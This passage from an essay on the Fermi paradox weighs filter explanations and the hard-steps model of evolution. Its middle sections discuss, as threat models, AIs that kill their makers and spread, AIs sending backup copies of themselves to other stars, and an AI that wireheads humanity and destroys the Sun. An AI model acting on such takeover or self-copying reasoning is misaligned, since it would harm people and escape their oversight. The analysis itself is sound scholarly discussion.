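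Garrett's optimistic biological assumptions create much of this problem. He notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the biological terms are a million times smaller than he assumes, civilisations could last 10 million years each and N would still be only 0.1. The failure of radio searches is as consistent with few civilisations ever arising as it is with his filter.

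*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's two conditions for a technological filter: practically every advanced civilisation discovers the technology, and the discovery almost always leads to disaster. The paper shows how a small yearly risk could meet the second condition. Suppose a million people have the means to end their civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing so. The risk to the civilisation is then 0.1% a year. At that rate, half of all civilisations are gone after about 700 years, and only one in 10^24 is left after some 56,000.

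The risk takes time to compound, though, and a civilisation may not need long to start expanding. At 0.1% a year, 61% of civilisations survive for 500 years, so most would get through if they could launch self-copying probes by then. The share would fall to one in 100 trillion only if all of them stayed on their home planets, exposed to the same risk, for about 32,000 years. This is the one place where the length of the transition matters a great deal, because a slow transition leaves more time for accidents. A fast transition, which many people find more frightening, would therefore weaken this kind of filter.

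### Growth that runs out of resources

Civilisations could also stop without any dangerous invention. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) question the assumption that a civilisation can keep growing exponentially. A civilisation cannot use more resources than it produces for long, and a single planet's finite mass and constant supply of sunlight limit production. Exponential growth must therefore slow or end in collapse. They cite Easter Island as a probable case of collapse, and the !Kung San of the Kalahari as people who are as intelligent as anyone else but whose population doesn't grow exponentially.

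Haqq-Misra and Baum then apply both outcomes, slowed growth and collapse, to the Galaxy. Civilisations that slowed down may exist in some numbers but have not had time to reach us. Others may have collapsed on their home planet, or after filling a solar system or even the Galaxy, and left ruins that nobody has found. Haqq-Misra and Baum conclude that the absence of visible civilisations can be evidence only against those that sustain exponential expansion. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) describes the survivors on this account as communities with steady or shrinking economies, too busy looking after their own planets to do anything spectacular.

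But filling a galaxy takes very little growth. If the number of settled systems rose by 1% per century, it would double about every 7,000 years. Going from one system to every star in the Galaxy would take 38 doublings, or about 265,000 years, which is less time than Hart's ships need to make the journey. Hart's frontier moves at a constant speed, so the volume behind it grows at most as the cube of time rather than exponentially. After 100,000 years it is growing by only 0.003% a year, which an economist would call stagnation.

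So expansion has to stop almost completely, not just slow down. A shortage on one planet doesn't obviously stop it, since every new system has its own sunlight and raw materials. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept much of this. They say the limit may lie beyond the planetary scale, that a sustainable humanity could still colonise the Galaxy, and that slow-growing civilisations might send out small probes. Their mechanism works as a filter only if shortages end a civilisation's space travel before it launches its first self-supporting colony or factory.

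### Growth that outruns its own solutions

A later model gives a reason why the crisis might come early. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, build on a study of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, which found that wealth, patents, crime and disease all grow faster than population. If a city's output is proportional to N^β, where N is its population and β is about 1.2, then doubling the population multiplies output by 2.3. Bettencourt and colleagues explain the surplus by the extra contacts between people in a larger city. Their growth equation is:

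dN/dt = (Y/E) N^β − (R/E) N

The left side is the growth of the population per year. Y N^β is the total supply of resources, R is the amount needed to maintain one person, and E is the amount needed to add another. With β equal to 1, growth is exponential and N stays finite at every date. With β above 1 and supply above maintenance, growth accelerates so fast that N becomes infinite at a definite date, which Wong and Bartlett call a singularity. A real city can't have infinite resources, so before that date it must either collapse or find an innovation that changes the terms of the equation and starts a new curve.

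The new curve also has a singularity, which comes sooner. The time before it is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the population at the start of the cycle. Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the whole world into one such city. The world would then need major innovations at shorter and shorter intervals, while accidents such as wars or floods of misinformation would become more likely to delay them. If even one innovation comes too late, the civilisation collapses or falls back, which they call burnout.

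Wong and Bartlett argue that a civilisation can escape if it recognises the pattern and learns to run itself without endless growth before it burns out. They call this change a "homeostatic awakening", and a civilisation that goes through it may last for a very long time. Their small-scale examples are the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, the reduction of nuclear arsenals after the Cold War and the moratorium on whaling. On this view, civilisations would have either very short or very long lives, and neither kind would spread through the Galaxy.

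How quickly the deadlines close in depends on β. At β = 1.2, the time between them halves only when the population grows 32-fold. Wong and Bartlett calculate that for any β between 1 and 2 the intervals add up to infinity, so a civilisation that met every deadline could go on forever. They think interactions between artificial agents might push β above 2, in which case the total time is finite and there is a hard limit to how long growth can last. The threshold of 2 applies if the population starts each cycle larger by a fixed amount. If it started each cycle larger by a fixed factor, the total time would be finite for any β above 1.

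The step from cities to civilisations is the weakest part of the model. In a published comment on it, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) object that a pattern found in cities need not hold for a planet. It doesn't even hold in all cities, since crime in Indian cities has a β of about 0.87. They also reinterpret the ruined cities that Wong and Bartlett cite, including Angkor and Babylon, as local failures whose people, skills and resources passed to neighbouring states. On this reading, human civilisation as a whole has never collapsed.

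Their other argument, that governments learn from crises, is a weaker objection. A vaccine developed in time is the kind of innovation the model requires, and the model allows for any number of successes before the first failure. World growth is a better test, and it has not accelerated since about 1900. Wong and Bartlett could reply that the connected world is too new to show up in such figures. They don't claim evidence for the hypothesis beyond the scaling laws, and they call for more data on this point.

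Even if every connected planet burns out, a civilisation spread across several stars could survive. The mechanism depends on rapid contact between people, and a message to the nearest stars takes years. Settlements around different stars would be separate networks, each with its own deadlines, and the failure of one would not bring down the rest. For the model to explain the silence, burnout therefore has to happen before the first lasting settlement, and an awakened civilisation must never send out even one self-copying probe. Jackson and Criado-Perez make the more general point that the model fails to explain the silence if even a small share of civilisations keep growing.

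Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes a gentler ending, in which prosperity and contraception push birth rates below replacement and the species gradually dies out. Assuming a long-run average of 1.35 children per woman, he projects about 10,000 humans in the year 3002, but he also has to assume that no group keeps having larger families.

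### An AI that replaces its makers is an expander

Resource shortages and falling birth rates leave nobody behind to expand, but an AI that kills its makers may survive. Gregory Lewis, in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, argues that hostile AI therefore can't be the main part of the filter. A machine that wipes out its makers and then spreads in search of resources counts as lasting, expanding life, so it has passed the filter. We have neither seen such a machine nor fallen victim to one. Lewis took the idea from an aside by Hanson, who wrote that the disaster ahead of us could not be an unfriendly super-AI "because that should be visible".

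The transition chance is the chance that a civilisation expands while still in charge of its machines, plus the chance that its machines expand without it. The absence of visible alien civilisations limits this total. If each galaxy has produced 93 million civilisations, as Garrett's numbers imply, then fewer than about one in 100 trillion can have given rise to an expanding AI, hostile or friendly.

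Lewis concludes that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead of us, the less they should expect AI to destroy us, since the many civilisations that fell to the filter evidently didn't leave expanding machines. Anyone confident that AI is the main danger should conclude that the filter is mostly behind us and that few civilisations get this far. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, the essay's online forum version, added that a late filter would imply some unidentified danger much more likely to stop us than a runaway AI.

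Another participant there asked who had ever proposed AI as the filter, and someone cited the futurist George Dvorsky and a line in Wikipedia. Garrett has since made the case in full. He seems aware of the difficulty, because he writes of calamities that end both the biological and the machine civilisation. The nuclear war he describes could do that, but his engineered virus would kill only the makers and leave the ASI in control of the planet.

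### Could the machines stay out of sight almost everywhere?

Defenders of an AI filter can say that the AI stops working when its makers die out, as Dougan does in a corollary to his main proposal. He argues that machines will never become conscious, so they will remain tools and stop working when the last of their owners dies. His evidence is that otherwise we would see machines colonising the universe. This is circular, since he uses the absence of visible machines to support the premise that is supposed to explain it. It is also unclear why consciousness should matter, since a probe that can mine, build and launch will spread whether or not it is conscious.

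In a more plausible version, an AI becomes able to kill everyone before it can run mines, factories and power stations by itself. Such a stage may well exist, and a civilisation could die out in it, but to explain the absence of visible civilisations, the catastrophe would have to happen during that stage practically every time. The stage also gets shorter if industrial automation keeps up with AI. The catastrophe would also have to be complete. Wong and Bartlett expect that some people would usually survive a collapse, or that another species would eventually build a new civilisation on the same planet. A recovery that takes 10,000 years, or even 10 million, is short compared with the age of the Galaxy, so civilisations could arise many times on one planet.

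Alternatively, the AI survives but has no use for the rest of the universe. Hanson called such an AI "unambitious" and thought that anyone who fears catastrophe mainly because of the filter should worry much more about unambitious machines than ambitious ones. A commenter on Lewis's essay imagined an AI ordered to keep everyone on Earth happy for as long as the Sun lasts. It stimulates the pleasure centres of every brain, destroys the Sun, and shuts itself down because its task is complete. Another commenter replied that a system trying to maximise its chance of success would first send out probes, in case the Sun had not been fully destroyed or somebody restored it. More matter and energy help with almost any goal, so on this argument an AI stays at home only if its makers gave it a reason to.

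Some authors think that capable machines would find their own reasons not to expand. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that AIs which rarely die and have plenty of resources might not multiply or spread densely, because each further expansion brings them less. The astronomer Sergei Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations will hand their most complex decisions to AI, and that a rational AI will give up on conquering the Galaxy if the main motives for doing so are prestige and romance.

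Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, replies to Popov that what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI with no interest in prestige might still want a backup copy of itself and its archives around another star, and sending one would take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of light speed has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could gather in well under a day. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 systems that Ivliev counts within 100 light years.

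Ivliev states the condition as pV > c, where p is the chance of a catastrophe at home, V the value of what would be lost, and c the cost of the backups. This overstates the case, because the relevant probability is the amount by which a backup lowers the chance of losing everything, and a distant copy that nobody can supervise might become a rival. A cautious AI could reasonably decide against making backups. But the point about numbers still holds, because only one AI among millions has to decide otherwise. Ivliev concludes that universal refusal is an unstable explanation, and he too places the difficult step before a civilisation has self-sustaining industry in space.

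The remaining reply is that the machines do expand, but so fast that nobody sees them coming. At 99.9% of light speed, a front from the far side of the Galaxy arrives only about 100 years after the light from its departure. One commenter on Lewis's essay reasoned that a young civilisation would then almost always see an empty sky, however many expanders there were. Others objected that in such a universe most civilisations with empty skies would have lived much earlier than we do, before the fronts had taken most of the planets.

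Even if fast expansion explains why we see no alien civilisations, it doesn't support the claim that AI is a filter. The commenter who proposed it acknowledged that every civilisation might manage the transition successfully and we would still see nothing. The explanation no longer depends on transitions stopping civilisations, but on a selection effect and an expansion front that arrives with almost no warning.

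A physical cause could affect civilisations far more uniformly than one that depends on the goals of AI systems. Another participant in the same discussion imagined an experiment that every civilisation eventually performs and that wrecks the planet in a way nobody could foresee. This would strike cautious and reckless civilisations alike and leave nothing behind that could expand through space. Nobody has any evidence of such an experiment.

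### Two questions about an AI catastrophe

Whether the silence makes an AI catastrophe more probable is a separate question from whether one is probable for other reasons. Some people confuse the two and conclude from Lewis's objection that AI is not very dangerous.

A small calculation shows how they differ. Suppose that civilisations at our stage are either common or very rare, and that either an expanding AI replaces a tenth of them or neither AIs nor civilisations ever expand. For simplicity, assume that the silence is practically impossible if civilisations are common and AIs replace a tenth of them, and certain in the other three cases. This ignores the selection effect, which would weaken the results.

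| Case | Even odds on rarity: before | After | 90% sure of rarity: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, AI takes over a tenth | 25% | 33% | 45% | 47% |
| Rare, no AI takeovers | 25% | 33% | 45% | 47% |
| Common, AI takes over a tenth | 25% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Common, no AI takeovers | 25% | 33% | 5% | 5% |
| **AI takes over a tenth, in total** | **50%** | **33%** | **50%** | **47%** |

The silence lowers the probability of expanding AI takeovers in both examples, considerably for someone who starts out undecided about how common civilisations are, but hardly at all for someone who already thought them rare. Lewis allows for this in his closing lines. He imagines a universe that would look just like ours, where a planet has one chance in a googol (10^100) of producing intelligent life, and that life then has a 90% risk of disaster in an intelligence explosion.

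The absence of visible alien civilisations is as much evidence against friendly AIs that expand as against hostile ones. It is therefore not evidence about what share of the transitions that produce an expanding AI go well for the makers, unless hostile AIs are more likely to expand than friendly ones.

By contrast, catastrophes that leave nothing behind fit a silent sky even if civilisations are common. On this basis, Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that the silence makes it somewhat more likely that humanity must move to sustainable development to avoid collapse, but doesn't prove this. The silence also makes it somewhat more likely that engineered diseases, or nuclear wars set off by AI, stop civilisations. How much more likely depends on how common one thought civilisations were beforehand, and on whether our own existence is evidence that they are common, as the Self-Indication Assumption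 implies.

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* makes this mistake. It argues that unless we are unique, some limit must stop civilisations before they grow by another five to seven orders of magnitude, so we have good reason to worry about the Great Filter but not about machines with an unlimited appetite for resources. But such machines could be a serious danger even if we are not unique. If a tenth of civilisations at our stage became expanders moving at a tenth of light speed, Kipping's limit would still allow one civilisation at our stage per 100,000 galaxies, or about a million in the visible universe at the density of galaxies he uses.

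The title of a 2014 post, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, states the choice more accurately, because it leaves open the possibility that the filter is early and AI is easy. One reply called the argument valid but the conclusion too strong. If there is a Great Filter, something surprising must be true, and the surprise might be that we have misunderstood the astrophysics.

If the filter came early, only evidence from Earth would help answer the second question, which is whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine and whether its makers could control it. Garrett's case for regulating AI rests on such evidence. He cites the speed of progress, military competition between states and the slowness of international agreement, none of which depends on his estimate of how long other civilisations last.

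## The view that intelligence is too rare for silence to tell us much

If the improbable steps lie behind us, few civilisations reach our stage, and we should expect an empty sky. The silence limits only the number of civilisations that reach our stage multiplied by the chance that each makes the transition to being visible. If that number is already small, the chance could be high or low, so the silence does not require a catastrophe that stops nearly every civilisation.

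### Multiplying best guesses

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) traces the paradox to the way people use the Drake equation. Most people enter one best guess for each factor and multiply. In effect, they claim to know every factor exactly, although some of their guesses could be wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude.

Replacing an uncertain probability with its average can make an empty Galaxy seem far too unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that the Galaxy has a billion suitable planets, and the chance that a civilisation arises on any one of them is either one in a million or one in 10^30. Biologists can't tell which, so they give each value a probability of 50%. The average of the two is about one in two million. Using that average gives an expected 500 civilisations and a chance of about 1 in 10^217 that the Galaxy is empty. The correct figure for an empty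 Galaxy is 50%, because there are about 1,000 civilisations if the first value is right and none if the second is.

The same thing happens if many factors are each a little uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues imagine nine factors that could each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine averages gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, and the chance that the galaxy is empty is then about 4 in 10^44. But when a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws make the product tiny.

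Sandberg and colleagues then did the calculation with real estimates. Published guesses at the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy run from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them are above 100. They first split these guesses into their factors and recombined the factors at random, so that one author's estimate for planets might be paired with another's for intelligence. They then repeated the calculation using their own range for each factor.

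| | Recombined published guesses | Their own ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of civilisations in the Galaxy | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median number | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that we are alone in the Galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from the origin of life. In the second calculation, the chance that life arises on a suitable planet is 1 − e^(−λVt), where V is the volume of the right chemical mixture, t is the time available, and λ is the rate at which life starts per unit of volume and time. V could vary by 20 orders of magnitude, since life may have needed a thin film of concentrated chemicals in an unusual place. λ is even more uncertain. If life began only when one particular long molecule assembled by chance, the expected wait grows exponentially with the length of the molecule.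 Sandberg and colleagues therefore centre λVt on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

That width is a judgement, and the result for the whole universe depends on it. If the standard deviation were 5 orders of magnitude instead of 50, with everything else unchanged, the chance of an empty Galaxy would still be about 30%, but the chance of an otherwise empty observable universe would fall to about 1%. Moderate uncertainty about the origin of life is therefore enough to make an empty Galaxy unsurprising, but an empty universe is unsurprising only if we take seriously the possibility that life is astronomically improbable.

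### Which factor the silence counts against

The figures in the table are what someone should have expected before looking for other civilisations. Finding none raises the chance that we are alone, but how much depends on what we count as the observation. The lack of signals from 1,000 nearby stars raises the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy only from 52% to 53%. If we instead count the observation as nobody ever having settled our part of the Galaxy, that chance rises to 99.6%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe rises from 38% to 85%.

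Almost all of this shift is in the estimated chance that life arises on a planet. The median estimate falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on the observation, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by a factor of 2 at most. The silence most reduces our estimate of whichever factor we knew least about. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct or that interstellar travel is impossible.

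This holds for the ranges they chose, but they let the fraction of civilisations that become detectable vary only between 1% and 100%, and accept that radical uncertainty about it could change the conclusion. Many people are that uncertain about the transition chance. Suppose someone starts with even odds between a transition chance of 10% and one of practically zero. Let r be the probability, judged before looking at the sky, that civilisations are so rare that we would see no expanders even if the chance were 10%. The probability of silence is then about r if the chance is 10%, and 1 if it is practically zero. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the chance is 10% moves from 50% to r/(1 + r).

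On Sandberg and colleagues' ranges, r is about 0.4, so confidence in the 10% hypothesis falls to about 29%, a real loss even though the paradox has supposedly dissolved. The silence stops mattering only as r approaches 1, which requires a positive reason to think that civilisations are rare.

### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter offered such a reason in 1983. Evolving intelligence took most of the time Earth had available. But the time evolution typically needs depends on biology and the Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be similar. If evolution typically needed far less time than the Sun allows, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it typically needs far more, most planets never produce intelligent life, and the few that do will mostly produce it late. Carter concluded that evolution typically needs far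 more time than a star like the Sun allows.

The argument assumes that unrelated timescales rarely match. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) checks this by comparing the length of Earth's year with the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides, and finds that only 38 come close. This supports the assumption, but it can't show that the timescales of evolution and the Sun are unrelated.

Carter's model assumes that intelligence requires n hard steps, meaning steps whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time T can be worked out one step at a time:

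1. A single step that happens at a rate a has a chance of 1 − e^(−aT) of happening by time T. If aT is small, this is very nearly aT.
2. Suppose a second step, with rate b, can happen only after the first. If the first happens at time s, the second has T − s left, and so a chance of b(T − s).
3. Adding up over all possible values of s gives ab × T²/2.
4. Each further step adds another rate and another power of T. For n steps the chance is the product of all n rates, multiplied by T^n and divided by n! (1 × 2 × … × n).

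A planet that stays habitable twice as long is therefore 2^n times as likely to succeed. With six steps, that is 64 times.

The same calculation shows when the steps happen on the planets that succeed. The chance of any set of dates is the product of the rates, whatever the dates are, so all sets of dates in the right order are equally likely. The dates are spread like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, T/(n + 1), and the last piece is the habitable time left after intelligence appears. A step that would normally take a trillion years takes no longer, on average, than one that would normally take 100 billion, because planets where either step took that long have no observers.

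### Counting Earth's steps

Suppose Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life appeared about 0.4 billion years later, and about 1.1 billion years of habitability remain for complex life. The total window, T, is then 5.3 billion years, which n hard steps divide into n + 1 intervals. If the remaining 1.1 billion years are a typical interval, n + 1 is 5.3/1.1, so n is about 4. If the 0.4 billion years before life are typical, n is about 12. The second estimate makes sense only if the origin of life was a hard step.

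Both estimates are rough because random pieces vary a lot in length. With n = 4, the first piece would be 0.4 billion years or shorter about 27% of the time. Six or seven steps fit the two dates together best, but any number from 3 to 13 fits at least half as well.

Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, estimates that the evolution of intelligence required between four and eight unlikely steps, with six as perhaps the best fit. His six are the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria, complex cells, sexual reproduction, large animals and humans. In 1983 he had allowed only one or two, because he thought Earth would stay habitable for another 5 billion years.

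The early appearance of life on Earth doesn't show that life starts easily. If later steps are hard, observers will find that life began early however unlikely it was, because a late start would have left no time for those steps. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) recounts how Spiegel and Turner showed that this one date is compatible with life being nearly certain or astronomically improbable, depending on what one believed beforehand. A later analysis by Kipping reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

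Counting the steps also doesn't show how hard they were, because their expected dates, given that all of them happened in time, don't depend on their rates. If each of six steps had an expected wait of 100 times the habitable period rather than 10 times, success would be about a million times less likely, but the fossil record would look the same. Yet the limit on the transition chance depends most on this difference.

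### How hard were they?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, reverse Carter's method by fixing the number of steps and using the dates to estimate how long each would normally take. Their steps are the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. Their prior for each step's duration gives equal weight to every order of magnitude between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10^19 years. They then correct for the fact that nobody could observe a history in which the steps came too late.

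The dates are strong evidence against fast steps, since a step that took a billion years on Earth is very unlikely to have a typical waiting time of 100 million years. But they barely help us estimate how slow a step is, because all typical waits much longer than Earth's habitable period fit the dates about equally well.

| Steps included | Probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of success: before the dates | After | Probability of more than a one-in-a-trillion chance: before | After |
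|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 66% | 25% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 51% | 6% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 39% | 1.4% |

The result depends heavily on the prior as well as the dates. With all four steps, the prior alone gave a 61% probability that the chance of success was below one in a trillion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate what prior would avoid their conclusion. In the three-step version, one would have to assume from the start that no step normally takes longer than about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that intelligence had better than a 10% chance of arising on Earth. They consider this cap unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life or of complex cells, but someone who thinks biology contains no steps that difficult could accept it.

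If the four-step result is right and each galaxy has a billion suitable planets, r is at least 0.89. Someone who started with even odds on a 10% transition chance would still give it at least 47% after taking the silence into account. This is the strongest quantitative support for the view that silence tells us little about the transition.

This view also assumes that our own existence is no evidence that civilisations are common. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, would reverse their result. They set it aside because it would also favour almost any bizarre theory that contains enough observers.

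The hard-step model makes a prediction that astronomers can test. Red dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars, last about a trillion years. Since the chance of success grows as T^n, their planets, if otherwise like Earth, should have produced nearly all observers. We orbit a yellow star, so if the model is right, something must make red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable than Earth. Finding that they are good homes for complex life would be strong evidence against the model.

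### Waiting for oxygen

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there may have been no hard steps. Carter wrote that he could hardly think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, but geologists have suggested several, the best known of which involves oxygen.

For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Complex cells need a little, animals need somewhat more, and humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's level, judging by the highest places where people live permanently. Oxygen did not reliably reach that level until 400 to 420 million years ago, so Earth has been fit for humans for only about the last 9% of its history. On this account, each step happened reasonably soon after conditions allowed it, and humans appeared late because the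 conditions they needed developed late.

But several of the steps seem to have happened only once, which is the usual reason for thinking them improbable. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations. The first is that repeat origins may have died out without leaving a trace. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. It has three known living species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have known.

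The other explanation is that once life has begun, it prevents life from beginning again. New life forming today would probably be eaten or outcompeted, and the oxygen that living things put into the air has destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen idea. They set the chance of the last two transitions to zero until oxygen had risen and vertebrates had reached land. Fast transitions then became much more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability still fell on rates that give intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of arising. A short delay after the conditions are right is weak evidence that a step is easy, because observers would see a short delay even if the step were hard.

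Carter's answer was that oxygen came from living things, so its rise could itself be one of the hard steps or the result of one. Mills and colleagues agree that a geological version of the hard-step model survives if the rise of oxygen was improbable, but they think it was probably only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved. This partly replaces one coincidence with another. If the pace at which oxygen accumulates has nothing to do with the Sun, the process could have taken a hundredth of the Sun's habitable span or a hundred times as long, yet it took most of that span. Their best answer is that slow geological processes, such as the cooling of Earth's interior, set the pace, and these naturally take billions of years. The match would then be a mild coincidence.

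In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replies that Mills and colleagues must also explain why the steps are roughly evenly spaced, and why the usual gap is about as long as the time Earth has left. He thinks this pattern would be a remarkable coincidence if there were not several hard steps.

The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates for hard steps, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years and a shortest gap of 0.5 to 0.6 billion. But the hard-step model predicts equal gaps only on average. If the three middle steps fell at random between the first and the last, the shortest of the four gaps would be at least 0.5 billion years less than 7% of the time. The candidates are therefore more evenly spaced than the model predicts, perhaps because Hanson and others have used even spacing as a test for choosing them. Hanson's point about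 the time left is stronger evidence, because nobody chose that number to fit the model.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-step model. If they are right, though, the absence of visible civilisations limits how high the transition chance can be. Suppose each galaxy has a billion suitable planets and one in a thousand produces a civilisation. Each galaxy would then have had a million civilisations. In Kipping's model, with expansion at a tenth of light speed and an early start, a transition chance of one in a trillion would then be enough to fill half the universe.

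### Why life on Mars would be bad news

In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) applies Hanson's point about life elsewhere to Mars, and hopes that the planet is lifeless. He argues that if life had started twice, independently, in one solar system, it must have started millions of times across the Galaxy, so its origin could not be the main part of the Great Filter. Fossil bacteria would therefore be bad news, and the skeleton of a small mammal would be much worse, because more complex life would rule out more of the past steps as the filter.

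Suppose someone is sure there is a single filter, and gives a 60% probability to the origin of life, 25% to complex cells, 5% to some later step in our past and 10% to something ahead of us. Finding microbes that arose independently of life on Earth would rule out the origin of life as the filter, and the probability that the filter lies ahead would rise from 10% to 25%. Finding complex cells that arose independently would raise it to 67%. Bostrom adds that there could be filters both behind and ahead of us, so even a sterile Mars would not mean we are safe.

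The hard-step formula shows how such discoveries would change the limit on the transition chance. The table again assumes a billion suitable planets per galaxy, and gives the transition chance at which expanders moving at a tenth of light speed would fill half the universe.

| Hard steps in our past | Each normally takes 10 times the habitable period | Each normally takes 100 times the habitable period |
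|---|---|---|
| Six | 1 in 1.3 million | about 70% |
| Five (life starts easily) | 1 in 77 million | 1 in 830 |
| Four (one more step is easy) | 1 in 3.8 billion | 1 in 410,000 |

Finding independent microbes would tighten the limit by a factor of about 60 in the first column and 600 in the second. That would be bad news, but a civilisation like ours could still have a reasonable chance if the remaining steps are hard enough. With five steps that each normally take 1,000 times the habitable period, there would again be no limit. The discovery would do more to weaken Sandberg and colleagues' main calculation, which depends mostly on uncertainty about the origin of life. If life arises on nearly every suitable planet, their other ranges leave only about a 10% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

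Nobody has made such a discovery yet. The leading candidate is a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls, which has leopard-like spots of a kind that microbes can produce on Earth. NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a sample from it in July 2024. Researchers have since found complex carbon in the rock, but Geo News' *Nasa rover takes a closer look at organic carbon on Mars* (2026) quotes one of the study's leaders, Kyle Uckert, as saying that this doesn't favour either a biological or a non-biological origin. Exame's *Nasa encontra possível pista de vida em Marte* (2026) reported in October that the sample was still only a potential biosignature, meaning that it may or may not have come from life.

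The rover can't settle the question, and the sample may stay on Mars for a long time. According to Qubit's *Újabb helyen bukkant ősi élet nyomaira a NASA marsjárója* (2026), NASA in effect cancelled its original plan to return the samples in January, and a revised mission has slipped to the 2030s. China plans to return its own Martian samples in 2031.

Even proof of life on Mars might not change the limit. Bostrom's argument requires that life there began independently, but meteorite impacts can throw rocks from one planet to the other. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that any Martian life would share an ancestor with life on Earth, and Carter finds it very plausible that our own first step happened on Mars. Chemical traces more than 3 billion years old might show that Mars once had life without showing whether that life was related to ours.

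Planets around other stars avoid most of this difficulty, since life would have much more trouble crossing between stars. The best-known claim so far came in 2025, when a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan reported signs of dimethyl sulphide in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18b. On Earth, this gas comes mostly from marine microbes. Other astronomers who analysed the same data disputed the detection.

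A survey of many atmospheres would be more useful than a disputed detection of a single gas. If the origin of life is a hard step, Mills and colleagues expect signs of life to be rare even on planets like Earth. If photosynthesis is the first hard step, many such planets should have life but no oxygen in their atmospheres, like the early Earth. If there are no hard steps, oxygen should be common on the older planets. Finding oxygen on most of those would suggest that both life and photosynthesis arise easily, which would remove two of Carter's six steps and move the limit to the bottom row of the table.

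## The grabby aliens model

Hard steps would make civilisations rare, and would also make most of them arise long after today, because the chance of completing several such steps rises steeply with the time available and most stars will far outlast the Sun. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) proposes that we are here so early because expanding civilisations will fill the universe within a few billion years, after which no civilisation like ours can appear.

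The grabby aliens model divides civilisations into loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they hold, and quiet ones, which lack at least one of these traits. A grabby civilisation is a simplified loud one. All grabby civilisations expand in every direction at the same constant speed, change how their territory looks, and prevent civilisations like ours from arising there. They never die out, and they stop expanding only where they meet another grabby civilisation.

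### Why our date looks early

The universe is 13.8 billion years old. Star formation has passed its peak, but only about 8% of interstellar gas has turned into stars so far. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and the smallest last some 2,000 times as long. Hanson and colleagues combine these facts with the hard-step rule. In their calculation, the rate at which advanced life appears at date t is proportional to

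∫ ρ(b) × (t − b)^(n−1) × S(t − b) db

Here b is the date a star forms, ρ(b) is the rate at which stars suitable for life form at that date, and n is the number of hard steps. S(t − b) is the share of planets that stay habitable for at least a time t − b, excluding any that stay habitable longer than a chosen maximum. The model includes this maximum because nobody knows whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life.

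The table gives the largest share of all advanced life that could have appeared by today, across several assumptions about star formation.

| Hard steps | Longest habitable lifetime of a planet | Share of advanced life that appears by today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 billion years | under 10.6% |
| 3 | 15 billion years | under 10% |
| 2 | 20 billion years | under 8.4% (12.4% if life strongly favours heavier stars) |
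| Any number | over a trillion years | under 1%, if stars of all masses suit life equally |

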